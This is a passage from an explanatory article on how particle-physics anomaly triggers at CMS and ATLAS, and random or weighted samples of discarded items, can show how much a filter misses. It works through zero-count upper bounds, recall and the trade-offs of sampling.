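The results from 2025 come mostly from simulation. Giacalone reports that, at the same total rate, the fifth version of AXOL1TL kept more events than the fourth for most of the simulated signals. It also outperformed a conventional trigger based on combined jet momentum while passing fewer events. ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector, began running its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, in May 2025. At the time of Giacalone's review, GELATO was passing one event a second at Level-1 and one every ten seconds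 at the next stage, far below its targets of 500 and 10 events a second.

A high recall on simulated signals means that the trigger would keep many such events if they occurred. Physicists can calculate recall even for particles that may not exist. But they choose which signals to simulate, so they can't easily test whether a trigger built to catch unexpected events would keep ones they haven't thought of.

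To claim a discovery, physicists conventionally require an excess of events five standard deviations above the expected background, which background alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. Measuring that excess requires a reliable estimate of the background, so the trigger must not create false bumps in the data through its selection of events. Gandrakota found no sign of such distortion in a preliminary check on pairs of jets, muons and photons.

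CMS has completed one search that used machine learning to find anomalies, but it used events from 2016 to 2018 that the ordinary triggers had kept. Vami describes how five methods each picked out the strangest 1% of events with two energetic jets, and physicists then looked for a bump in the combined mass of the jets. The largest excess was 2.9 standard deviations, but searching in many places makes it more likely that an excess that large will appear by chance. If the search amounted to 50 independent looks (an invented number), background alone would produce one somewhere about 9% of the time.

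To check that the approach could find a real signal, the same team applied it to other data without giving it any information about the top quark, and it detected the particle with a significance above ten standard deviations. By comparing the selected events with the rest, the team could also work out the particle's mass and that its decay involved a b quark. In simulations, all five methods were more sensitive than a general search and less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal. The lower sensitivity seems acceptable because the methods can be used without knowing the signal in advance.

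Nobody has yet reported a comparable search of the 740 million events that only the anomaly triggers kept. Vami calls it the next step.

### What 3,000 discards can prove

Most organisations that use a filter could copy the zero-bias sample more easily than an anomaly trigger. They would pick some rejected items at random, have a person examine them, and count the relevant ones. The count will usually be zero, and the strength of that evidence depends on the sample size.

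If a fraction p of the discards is relevant, the chance that n random discards contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any larger fraction would have produced an empty sample less than one time in twenty. For small fractions the answer is close to:

upper bound = 3 ÷ n

If a sample of 3,000 discarded items contains no relevant ones, the upper bound on the share of discarded items that are relevant is therefore 0.1%. The filter in the million-item example discarded 989,911 items, so even with that sample result it could have missed about 990 relevant ones. It passed on 90 relevant items, so its recall could be as low as about 8%.

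The filter in the example actually missed ten items, for a recall of 90%. A sample of 3,000 discards would contain 0.03 of them on average, and none at all 97% of the time. Reviewing the sample at thirty seconds an item would take 25 hours and leave the reviewer unable to tell a good filter from a terrible one. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the ten misses, the reviewer would need to examine about 256,000 discards, which is more than a year's work.

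The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every relevant item. If the reviewer recognises only 90%, the bound rises to about 1,100 misses.

Physicists can draw much larger samples because software examines them, but the processes they look for are also rarer. If they searched three billion zero-bias events and found no trace of a process, it could still occur once in a billion events, which at the LHC means once every 33 seconds, or about 2,600 times a day.

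A small random sample is still useful because it catches large failures. A software fault might make the filter reject a whole class of relevant reports. If those reports made up 0.5% of the discards, a random sample of 3,000 discards would contain about 15 of them, and someone would notice within a day or two.

### Looking where misses are likely

An organisation can improve its chances of catching a filter's misses by examining more of the discards that seem likely to be misses. The obvious candidates are uncertain items, which scored just below the threshold, and unusual items, which are unlike anything the filter was designed to recognise. CMS looks for both kinds. Its prescaled triggers sample events below the main thresholds, and its anomaly triggers select unusual events.

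Suppose the most uncertain or unusual 1% of the discards (9,899 items) contains six of the ten misses. A reviewer with time for 3,000 items could take 2,500 from this group and 500 at random from the rest.

| How the reviewer chooses 3,000 discards | Chance of finding a miss | Misses still possible if none turns up (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 3% | About 990 |
| 2,500 uncertain or unusual, 500 from the rest | 83% | About 5,900 |

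Weighting the sample makes it far more likely that the reviewer will find a miss and learn what the filter gets wrong. The reviewer can also estimate the total number of misses in the group if the organisation recorded how it drew the sample. Each miss found among the 2,500 represents about four in the group, so finding two would suggest a total of about eight.

But the guarantee gets weaker, because only 500 items now represent the other 980,012 discards, and finding no misses among those 500 still allows a miss rate of up to 0.6%. An organisation that wants to improve its filter should weight the sample heavily, but one that has to certify how much the filter misses needs a large random sample. At base rates this low, it may have to admit that it cannot review enough items.

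Weighted sampling misses items that the filter wrongly rejected with high confidence and that look ordinary by the organisation's measure of strangeness. The anomaly triggers at CMS are more likely to select events with many objects and high energy, most of which the ordinary triggers keep anyway. *DECADE* (2025) argues that existing anomaly triggers miss lower-energy anomalies for this reason. It proposes a separate threshold for each level of momentum, so that the trigger keeps the strangest events at each level. This corrects a known bias, but the trigger would still miss an anomaly that is ordinary in every measured quantity.

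A physicist would meet such anomalies only through bad luck, but an intelligence agency has to expect them, because an adversary who knows that analysts examine strange items will try to look normal. The 500 random items are the part of the sample that such an adversary cannot plan around. However, with four misses among 980,012 items, a random selection of 500 would include a miss only about once in 500 tries.
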